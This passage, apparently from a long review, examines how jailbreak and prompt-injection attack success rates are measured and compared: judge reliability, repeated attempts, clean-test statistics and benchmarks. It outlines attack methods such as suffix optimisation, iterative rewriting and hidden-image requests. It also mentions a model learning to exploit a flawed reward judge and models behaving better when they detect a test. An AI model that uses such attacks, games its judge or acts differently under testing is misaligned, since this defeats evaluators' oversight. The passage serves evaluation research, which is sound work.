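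A flaw in a judge is also harmless until the attacker finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied models that learnt mathematics with a judge's approval as their only reward. One judge was deliberately designed to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the result. One model began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned rewards. Another model, without the same preparatory training, produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learnt to exploit the flaw. The researchers detected exploitation by comparing how often the judge accepted wrong answers during training with the rate beforehand. A red team could do the same by having people label a few answers at regular intervals.

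### When the harm depends on a picture

If a canteen assistant receives a picture of a meal with the request "Serve this to Ana" and replies "Approved", a judge that reads only the text cannot determine whether the attack succeeded, because that depends on the meal.

Many experiments avoid this problem by giving the judge a written version of the harmful request. Chen and colleagues, who compared attack pictures in October 2026, gave their judge the request and the answer but not the picture. Azulay and colleagues gave their judges the original request hidden in the pictures and recorded misunderstandings separately from refusals.

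This works when someone has written down the harmful request before the attack begins. In the canteen example, the tester could tell the judge that Ana is allergic to peanuts and that the picture shows a peanut bar. It is less reliable when an attacker model invents new pictures during the search, because the image generator may not draw what the attacker described. If the generator drew an oat bar instead, a judge relying on the description would count a harmless approval as a success.

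A judge that sees the picture could catch this mistake, but it might misread the picture or be misled by the same doctored pixels as the target. People should therefore check some of the pictures as well as the answers. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to measure a judge's errors. Eight trained annotators labelled whether 2,869 answers, drawn from different models, types of attack and categories of harm, contained content that broke the rules. The researchers then compared the automatic verdicts with these labels. In the canteen example, annotators would have to judge the picture, the request and the reply together.

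### Scoring the request and the answer

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, proposes scoring the request and the answer separately. Graders score the request before they read the answer, so that the answer doesn't affect how malicious the request seems. They then score how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets working code only has to choose a target, while one who gets only an explanation also has to write the program.

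The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-level failure if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation because several harmless-looking answers may add up to a working tool. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

This approach would work for the canteen example if graders treated the picture as part of the request. They could mark "Serve this to Ana" with a picture of a peanut bar as dangerous before reading the reply, and "Approved" would then be a serious failure. But asking what the user still has to supply only measures how usable an answer is. The answer may add nothing to what is freely available, as when a model writes a working scanner but the user could have downloaded a similar one for free with no more effort.

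## When attack success rates can be compared, and what a clean test proves

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may measure different things. Suppose one attack extracts the bakery's recipes 65 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. The team with the higher figure may have made more attempts, asked for recipes that were easier to extract or attacked a chatbot with looser settings.

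Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw an analogy with a medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on the old one. Doctors use such figures to estimate how future patients would do. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be misleading, however many patients took part, yet researchers often compare attacks in much this way.

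### What a success rate estimates

On this account, a success rate is an estimate of a quantity that depends on three choices. The success criteria *s* determine which answers count. The goal distribution *D* determines which harmful requests the attacker makes, and in what proportions. The conditions *C* cover what the attacker knows, controls and can spend. The quantity is

*α* = *P*(success according to *s*, for a goal drawn from *D*, under *C*).

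Chouldechova and colleagues say that two attack success rates can be compared when two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two values of *α* must support the intended claim. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate must be a good estimate of its own *α*. For example, to claim that one chatbot is safer than another, a tester would normally change only the chatbot and keep the criteria, the goals and the attacker's resources the same.

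Repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains a new model on the requests in a public test, the test no longer measures the same thing for the new model as for the old one. A comparison can also be fair when the procedures differ. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it can use one definition of toxic speech for both.

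This matters when someone calculates an attack success rate and compares it with another, but not when a red team only wants examples of failures to fix.

### One attempt or the best of many

An attack success rate usually measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded, so it depends on how many attempts each goal gets.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The paper reported that the attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31 per cent for GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG spent 500 steps optimising a suffix and then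 got a single answer. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per answer will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98 per cent of the time. A fairer test would have let GCG try 392 of the suffixes it produced during optimisation.

In general, if an attack on some goal succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

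1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.02 and *K* = 50 this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. But a 2 per cent average can also hide large differences between goals. The table shows three ways it can arise, with all figures in per cent:

| Chance of success on each goal | One attempt | At least one success in 50 | All 50 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent on every goal | 2 | 64 | almost 0 |
| 20 per cent on a tenth of goals, none on the rest | 2 | 10 | almost 0 |
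| Certain on 2 per cent of goals, none on the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For any given average, the best-of-50 figure is highest when every goal has the same odds of success, because extra attempts help most when those odds are spread evenly rather than concentrated in a few goals. The last column uses a stricter rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds. That rule measures how reliable an attack is, and its figure falls or stays level with more attempts. The middle column is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one recipe.

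Published rates can be ambiguous in the same way even when they state the number of attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. This could mean that each attempt has a 6.7 per cent chance of success, in which case at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. It could also mean that attacks always succeed for half the goals and never for the other half, in which case the success rate would be 50 per cent whether attackers made one attempt or 100.

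Measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been 38 per cent with ten and 99 per cent with 100. Probably either some goals were much harder than others or later attempts repeated earlier mistakes.

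### Asking the same question again

Chouldechova and colleagues investigated why Generation Exploitation had looked so strong. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 and collected 49 answers to each request at each setting. They varied several settings, including temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. On the 13B chat model, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers, however, rose steadily with temperature.

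Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed. But they also gave a small chance of success to requests that previously had almost none, and 49 attempts were often enough for one to succeed. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from combining random answers with many attempts. This was less clear on the 7B chat model, where the single-answer success rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

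Repetition may explain much of the success of more elaborate attacks too. An earlier study gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request and compared them with a baseline of sending the plain request once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded on 31 per cent of requests and the best jailbreak on 88 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature and succeeded on 83 per cent. They used a different judge, so the five-point difference means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60 per cent on this model. Researchers who report the best of 50 attempts should show that their attack beats sending the plain request 50 times.

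Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Llama 2 7B answered none of 50 plain harmful requests when asked once. When they made each request 100 times, half the requests drew at least one answer that their strictest automated judge accepted, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42 per cent. They suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, but acknowledge that the judge may instead have wrongly accepted a few incoherent answers among so many.

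Extra attempts help only if they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent the same encoded prompt 100 times to a target running at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the 100 attempts were nearly equivalent to one. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means nearly all the responses were different.

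### Rankings that change with the budget

Extra attempts can help some attacks more than others, so a ranking based on one attempt may not hold after many. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an example on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that used a trained model to write suffixes did better with a single attempt, but one that just changed letters and capitals at random had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6 per cent of goals and the model-written suffixes on 75.2 per cent.

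Nguyen and colleagues saw an even larger reversal on Vicuna. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 per cent of goals with up to 25 answers per goal, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32 per cent with one answer per goal. When they allowed both attacks at most five answers per goal, DeepInception rose to 66 per cent and the rewriting attack fell to 16 per cent. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They also ran each version only once, on 50 goals.

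Running 1,000 attempts on every goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the result from 100. The obvious method is to take each goal's observed success rate and apply the formula for *K* attempts. This treats any goal that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable, so it tends to underestimate the risk. They instead assumed that the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken after many attempts then shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−*a*), where *N* is the number of attempts and *a* depends on how many goals have very low odds. If 100 attempts break 70 per cent of goals and *a* is 0.3, the predicted share unbroken after 1,000 attempts is

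0.30 × (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.3 ≈ 0.15,

so about 85 per cent of goals would have succeeded. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, this method's predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

It also helps to know which attacks account for the average success rate. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) repeated each of 384 attacks 50 times against an application built on GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. They showed a language model pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and had it write better instructions for the attacker model. This improved the attacks more than using pairs sorted by a single try of each attack, since a weak attack can succeed once by luck.

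### Equal budgets, different tests

Even when the number of attempts is fixed, attack success rates for the same model can differ widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent for 200. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 3.77 per cent in OpenAI's indirect tests and 0.05 per cent on GPT-Red's direct injections.

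Better comparisons use the same test and the same number of attempts for every model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces one in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenfold difference could be larger or smaller with one attempt or 1,000. It may also depend on which models the attackers had practised on.

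The requests used to test an attack may not be harmful. The study of 17 jailbreaks included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which breaks no reasonable policy. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the study's ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's rules at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several of these asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, so a "yes" was weak evidence that it would. The study's finding that models were especially vulnerable in this category may therefore reflect the questions more than the models.

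Success rates are also hard to compare between categories of harm, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the hate-speech requests were more blatant. The judge can also create a difference where none exists. In one of Chouldechova's examples, two models each fail half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent. The judge misses more failures than it falsely reports for the first model, and does the opposite for the second.

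A fair comparison can still use too few requests to detect a real difference between models. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests and another to 0.5 per cent. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester would need about 3,700 requests per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 requests, the chance is about 23 per cent.

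### How much a clean sheet proves

Kaur's single-author preprint from July 2026 is mainly about what to conclude when every attack fails. Its harm rates are assumptions, but its algebra is simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose the canteen assistant is either unsafe, approving a share *p* of dangerous meals, or acceptable, approving a smaller share *rp*. If *r* is 0.5, the acceptable version makes half as many mistakes. The canteen tests it with *n* dangerous requests, and it refuses them all. An unsafe assistant refuses one request with probability 1 − *p*, so it refuses *n* independent requests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an acceptable one, the probability is (1 − *rp*)^*n*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet:

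Λ = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the assistant is unsafe after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 would leave them unchanged, and a ratio of 0.5 would halve them. To bring the ratio down to some target *τ*, the canteen has to solve for *n*:

*n* ≥ ln *τ* ÷ ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln *τ* ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*)].

With *p* at 1 per cent and *r* at 0.5, halving the odds that the assistant is unsafe takes 138 clean requests. If the canteen started with even odds, its probability that the assistant is unsafe would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, even 520 clean requests give a ratio of only 0.77, and the probability falls from 50 to 44 per cent. An unsafe assistant would give a clean result on a test of that size 59 per cent of the time.

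The table gives the number of requests needed for larger changes, still with *r* at 0.5. Each column refers to the harm rate *p* of the unsafe version:

| Odds of being unsafe fall by a factor of | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

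How much a clean test must lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are *O* before the test, a clean result justifies release when Λ is at most 1 ÷ (*LO*). With even odds and *L* at 100, the developer needs a Λ of at most 0.01, as in the bottom row.

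Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the largest feasible test. On that assumption, a clean test cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. For these rarer harms, she argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark. The limit of 100,000 is a judgement about cost, and automation could raise it, but every tenfold fall in the harm rate would still require ten times as many trials.

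These numbers also depend on which two possibilities the tester compares. Telling a 1 per cent failure rate from 0.5 per cent takes 138 requests, but telling it from zero takes only 69. A developer who has no particular pair in mind can report an upper bound instead. If a test has *n* independent trials and no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. For 520 trials this is 0.57 per cent, about one in 174.

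The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.3 per cent. The result would roughly halve the odds that the failure rate is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent, but would lower the odds that it is 0.1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent by only about 6 per cent. This is encouraging, but it is far too little evidence to show that the problem is solved for an agent that reads thousands of web pages a day.

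These limits apply only to requests like those in the test. If real attackers use tricks that the test leaves out, a test in which no attack succeeded puts no upper limit on how often those tricks work. Kaur found that two common benchmarks differed from 9,089 ordinary user messages, but such benchmarks are meant to represent real attacks, and the finding doesn't show that they differ from those.

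### When one failure counts for less

It seems natural that one harmful answer should count for more than any number of refusals. Kaur shows that this is not always so. If exactly one of *n* requests succeeds, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1 ÷ *r*) × [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *rp*)]^(*n* − 1).

With 520 requests, *p* at 0.1 per cent and *r* at 0.5, the failure multiplies the odds of the unsafe version by 1.54. A test with no failures would have lowered them by about a quarter, which is weaker evidence. If *p* is above about 0.13 per cent, the clean test is the stronger evidence.

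The comparison can mislead at higher failure rates. Kaur says that when an unsafe assistant fails 1 per cent of the time, a test with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one. At that rate, an unsafe assistant would approve about five of the 520 dangerous meals, and an acceptable one between two and three. A single approval is therefore also evidence that the assistant is acceptable, though weaker evidence than no approvals.

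A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can give that answer, whereas no number of refusals can rule it out. If the canteen can't tolerate a single dangerous meal, one approval of such a meal is enough to reject the assistant, whatever the average rate.

### Attackers that break everything

The same reasoning applies to red teams that adapt their attacks. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a red team succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by *q*₁ ÷ *q*₀. A failure multiplies them by

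(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀).

Suppose one bakery chatbot often gives its secret recipe to curious customers, while another gives it up only under expert attack. An expert who extracts the recipe from either kind 90 per cent of the time learns nothing from succeeding, because success was just as likely with the safer chatbot. Failing would be equally uninformative. The table shows how the evidence depends on both probabilities. The first three rows use Kaur's figures, which are illustrations and not measurements, and the last shows an even stronger attacker:

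| Success against unsafe models (per cent) | Success against acceptable models (per cent) | A success multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by | A failure divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 90 | 85 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9 | 95 | 1.05 | 50 |

An attack success rate gives only one of these probabilities, so a high rate doesn't make an attack a good test. When a red team like the one in the top row fails once, the odds fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would need about 4,400 clean requests to lower them as much.

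The bottom row shows what may happen as automated attackers improve. If an attacker breaks nearly every model, testers can learn almost nothing from its successes about which models are safer, but a failure could be strong evidence that a model is safe. RedDarwin's agent succeeded on all 50 requests against GPT-5.6 Sol and on 46 of 50 against Claude Sonnet 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To compare such models, testers would have to restrict the attacker, for example by allowing fewer queries, until it succeeds much more often against some models than others.

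Whether a successful attack proves anything therefore depends on the claim being tested. If a developer claims that no attacker with a certain budget can break a defence, *q*₀ is zero by definition and one genuine success within that budget refutes the claim. The adaptive attacks on 12 published defences were informative because the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they would be poor evidence that those 12 were worse than other defences.

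The two probabilities are harder to measure than to use. To measure *q*₁, a developer needs to check how often the red team finds the dangerous behaviour in a positive control, a model known to have it. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. To measure *q*₀, the developer needs a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to establish. A target that behaves better when it detects a test would also undermine the comparison, since the red team could easily find the behaviour in the control and still miss it in the target.

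### When attempts depend on each other

The calculations for repeated attempts and clean tests multiply the probabilities of separate trials, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Adaptive searches are designed to make each attempt depend on earlier ones. PAIR, for instance, uses the target's last reply to write its next prompt, so three rounds of one search are not three independent trials.

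Kaur's solution counts the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. Another trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. PAIR's 30 parallel searches of up to three rounds would then count as at most 30 trials, not 90.

Even separate campaigns may share a weakness. Suppose a red team succeeds 90 per cent of the time against unsafe models and 10 per cent of the time against acceptable ones. Ten independent failures would lower the odds that the target model is unsafe by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. But if every campaign uses the same attacker model, and the result depends only on the attacker's blind spots, then all ten campaigns will fail whenever one does. Together, the ten failures would lower the odds only by a factor of nine.

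Fixed benchmarks have a milder version of this problem because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of *m* and the correlation within a group is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

If AdvBench's 520 prompts fall into groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Repeated answers to the same prompt need similar care. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card didn't give the number of bad answers among the 1,640, so the result doesn't show how often a user would see one.

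Dependence can also help the tester. The rule that a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many trials assumes that the tester samples blindly, whereas a search that learns from near misses might find a rare failure in far fewer queries. Kaur calls this the most important open question about her limits. She suspects, but doesn't prove, that adaptive testing won't overcome them if a model recognises tests and follows a single strategy throughout, because extra prompts would then mostly reveal the same strategy. To help settle the question, researchers could train failures of known rarity into a model, then measure how many queries adaptive attackers and random sampling each need to find them.

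## What a common standard would have to fix

Attack success rates can be compared only if the tests use the same attack goals, the same definition of success and the same limits on the attacker. Chen and colleagues called for a standardised evaluation, which would set these before testing. Existing benchmarks already set some of them.

HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and JailbreakBench (2024) are still widely used. MM-SafetyBench, JailBreakV-28K and VLJailbreakBench (which Wang and colleagues built with IDEATOR) are collections of ready-made attacks on vision-language models. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) combines such a collection with a toolbox of attacks and defences. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent benchmark, which comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities.

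| Benchmark | Year | Size | Channels | Attacks | Judge | Over-refusal scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 2024 | 510 harmful goals | Text, plus pictures for 110 goals | Any automated method | Trained classifier, with a separate check for copied text | No |
| JailbreakBench | 2024 | 100 harmful goals | Text | Any method whose prompts are public | Prompted model | Yes |
| MM-SafetyBench | 2024 | 5,040 text-image pairs | Text and picture | One fixed method | Prompted model | No |
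| JailBreakV-28K | 2024 | 28,000 test cases | Text and picture | Five fixed methods | Guard model | No |
| VLJailbreakBench | 2025 | 3,654 text-image pairs | Text and picture | Fixed attacks from IDEATOR | Prompted model | No |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | 2025 | 50 categories of risk | Text and picture | 13 methods | Ratings for harm, relevance and detail | No |
| MLCommons v1.0 | 2026 | 264 harmful requests | Text | 12 secret methods, one message each | Panel of models, calibrated against people | No |

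Only JailbreakBench scores over-refusal, and it covers text alone. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports results from version 0.5 of MLCommons' benchmark for 39 text models and five systems that also took images, but version 1.0 leaves images out.

### What HarmBench solved

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. Researchers had also overlooked the effect of the length of the target model's reply. Varying it could change the attack success rate by up to 30 per cent when the judge checked for stock phrases, presumably because a longer reply has more chances to contain one.

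HarmBench divides a test into three steps:

1. The attack method turns each harmful goal into one or more test prompts.
2. The target, with any defence, answers each prompt in up to 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token.
3. A classifier decides whether each answer achieves the goal.

The attack success rate for a goal is the share of its test prompts that succeed. A new attack changes only the first step and a new defence changes only the second, so results from different papers can be compared. Researchers may tune their methods on 100 of the goals but not on the other 410.

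Mazeika and colleagues also tested candidate judges on three tricky kinds of answer: a refusal followed by compliance, random harmless text, and an answer to a different harmful request. Many of the judges used in earlier papers did badly. The first comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, and no attack or defence worked well in every case.

Always choosing the most likely token makes the results repeatable, but it can miss answers that a model gives only occasionally, which matter to an attacker who can ask 50 times. Averaging over prompts also records one success in ten as 10 per cent, although an attacker may need only one.

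### Fixed prompts or a fixed procedure

A fixed set of prompts gives every model the same test, and a developer can rerun it after each change, but the attacks become outdated. Scale AI's fixed test, *Adversarial Robustness*, used 1,000 prompts written by people, and the company has marked it as deprecated as of January 2025.

A fixed set also favours or penalises particular models, depending on how it was built. For the harder part of VLJailbreakBench, Gemini models attacked GPT-4o mini, and Wang and colleagues apparently kept only the attacks that worked. GPT-4o mini then had the highest attack success rate of the 11 models tested, at 72.2 per cent, compared with 46.3 for GPT-4o and 19.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since even that rate is well below 100 per cent, many attacks that had worked once seem to have failed on the second try or with a different judge. One Gemini model helped to write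 the attacks, judged the answers and was among the 11 models tested.

The alternative is to fix the procedure and let the prompts vary. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, describes one such test in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It collected more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations of them against each of four models, plus 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

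None of the 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak. If they count as independent trials, this suggests that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such combinations would be. The estimate applies only to combinations of those published techniques. RedDarwin's agent jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 of its requests, but it could choose a different attack for each one. FAR.AI wanted a single attack that would work on most requests. It calls its test a floor and says that passing doesn't make a model secure.

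### Public or secret tests

JailbreakBench requires researchers to publish their attack prompts so others can check the results and build on them. But developers can train on public prompts and attackers can copy them, so MLCommons lets only approved auditors see its attack techniques, altered prompts, code and the models that make up its judge. It publishes its scoring rules, the judge's error rates and a taxonomy of attacks.

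Secrecy makes a good result harder to interpret, because an outsider can't tell whether the model was strong or the attacks were weak. It also limits which models a tester can test, since sending a secret prompt to a company's model reveals the prompt to that company. MLCommons left closed models out of version 1.0 partly for this reason and partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. The benchmark therefore has no results for most leading commercial models.

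A standard could publish some prompts and keep others private. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a set of just over 1,000 expert-written attack prompts, 500 of them public. If the two parts are equally difficult and a model does much better on the public part, its developer probably trained it on those prompts, deliberately or not.

### Which attackers, and how many tries

MLCommons gives the attacker one message per attempt and no chance to revise it after seeing the reply. Testers send each harmful request as it stands, then again in a form altered by a known jailbreak technique. The benchmark reports the difference as the Resilience Gap:

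gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack.

Across eight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5 points ((3 × 21 − 5 × 0.5) ÷ 8 ≈ 7.6), so the attacks had almost no net effect on them.

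This may mean that the larger models are robust, or that the attacks suited them badly. The team chose each attack's settings by trying them on three other models, two of them small, and didn't adapt them to each target. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that single-turn benchmarks such as HarmBench and MLCommons' AILuminate understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. The human testers' large lead in Li and colleagues' experiment, where most successful attacks took several turns, supports this.

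Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that these models may have refused prompts that looked like jailbreaks, regardless of content. A standard could check this by disguising harmless requests in the same ways, so that a chatbot that refused every encoded message would lose marks for refusing the harmless ones. Fortress pairs each attack prompt with a harmless one, and *Omni-UBench* combines wording taken from an attack with a harmless picture.

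A standard could set the attacker's budget in queries or in money. Providers can count and limit queries, but a query count leaves out work done elsewhere, such as computing a GCG suffix on an open model. A budget in money covers both the queries and this other work, but prices change, so the standard would also need published prices and query counts.

Models that help to write the attacks should not be among those tested. MLCommons had this rule but broke it by accident with Qwen2.5-7B, which had helped to write one of the 11 scored attacks. If *R* is this model's unsafe rate under all 11 attacks, and the affected attack always succeeded, removing it would leave (11*R* − 1) ÷ 10. That is lower than *R* by

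(1 − *R*) ÷ 10.

With *R* at 30 per cent, for example, the mistake could have added at most 7 points. Maple and colleagues say the mistake didn't change the model's grade.

### The model or the whole product

Testing a model without filters shows what its own training achieves. This is useful to a company that plans to add its own filters, and for open models, whose users can remove any filter. But most people use a finished product, and filters can change the result completely. Jia and colleagues added various defences to GPT-4o and measured these attack success rates, in per cent:

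| Added defence | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 21.6 | 9.4 | 55.7 |
| JailGuard | 3.1 | 9.1 | 56.1 |
| AdaShield, static warning | 9.1 | 1.3 | 37.9 |
| QGuard | 18.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

QGuard, a guard model, stopped nearly all the MML attacks, which hide a request in a transformed image, but few of the CS-DJ attacks. JailGuard did the reverse. The results don't include the share of harmless requests that each defence blocked, so we can't tell which would make the better product.

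A standard could require separate tests for individual prompts and for the entire system. The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has steps for each. Testers would also have to record the date and settings, because products change. MLCommons lost two of its ten planned models when the service that hosted them changed what it offered.

### The same goal in words and pictures

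HarmBench includes pictures, but its picture goals differ from its text goals, so subtracting one success rate from the other would mix the effect of the pictures with the difficulty of the goals. VLJailbreakBench contains only combined attacks, so it has no text-only rate to subtract. *MMJailBench* (2026), a newer "factorized" benchmark, is designed to separate these multimodal weaknesses.

A standard could include three versions of each goal. For the chatbot that must not say "green", the first might be the typed question "What colour is grass?" and the second might be the same question printed in an image. The third could be "What colour is this?" with a photograph of a lawn. Each version would get the same number of attempts and the same judge.

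Suppose a test has 200 goals. Eight succeed both as text and in the combined version, 30 succeed only in the combined version, and 6 only as text. The cross-modal gap is then

(8 + 30) ÷ 200 − (8 + 6) ÷ 200 = 12 percentage points.

Matching also shows that adding the picture made six attacks fail, which the two overall rates would hide.

Some of the best picture attacks may have no close equivalent in text, so a test limited to matched versions could understate what an attacker with pictures can do. A standard could use the matched goals to measure the gap between text and picture attacks, and let attackers use any picture in a separate part.

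The test also needs to check that the model understood the picture. In Jia's experiments, MML succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.3 per cent on DeepSeek-VL2. DeepSeek's replies averaged 1.19 out of 5 for how well they matched the request, below Claude Sonnet 4's 2.27, even though Claude resisted more than nine in ten of these attacks. DeepSeek probably couldn't decode the message. Giving it a harmless message hidden in the same way would show whether it could.

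### Who runs the test

Developers can test a model before release and have full access to it, but they also decide what to publish. Outside companies have less of a conflict of interest, though they are not always independent. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models privately for leading AI laboratories, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks in December. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps control of the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the laboratories it ranks, and it developed 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA.

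A consortium such as MLCommons can share the costs and draw on many organisations, but these may include companies with their own models to protect. Contributors to version 1.0 include employees of NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice. Developers could keep their models' names out of the results only if the licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and no developer did so.

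A second team should repeat part of the test, no matter who ran it first. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the result depends on the testers.

### Repeatable tests and fresh attacks

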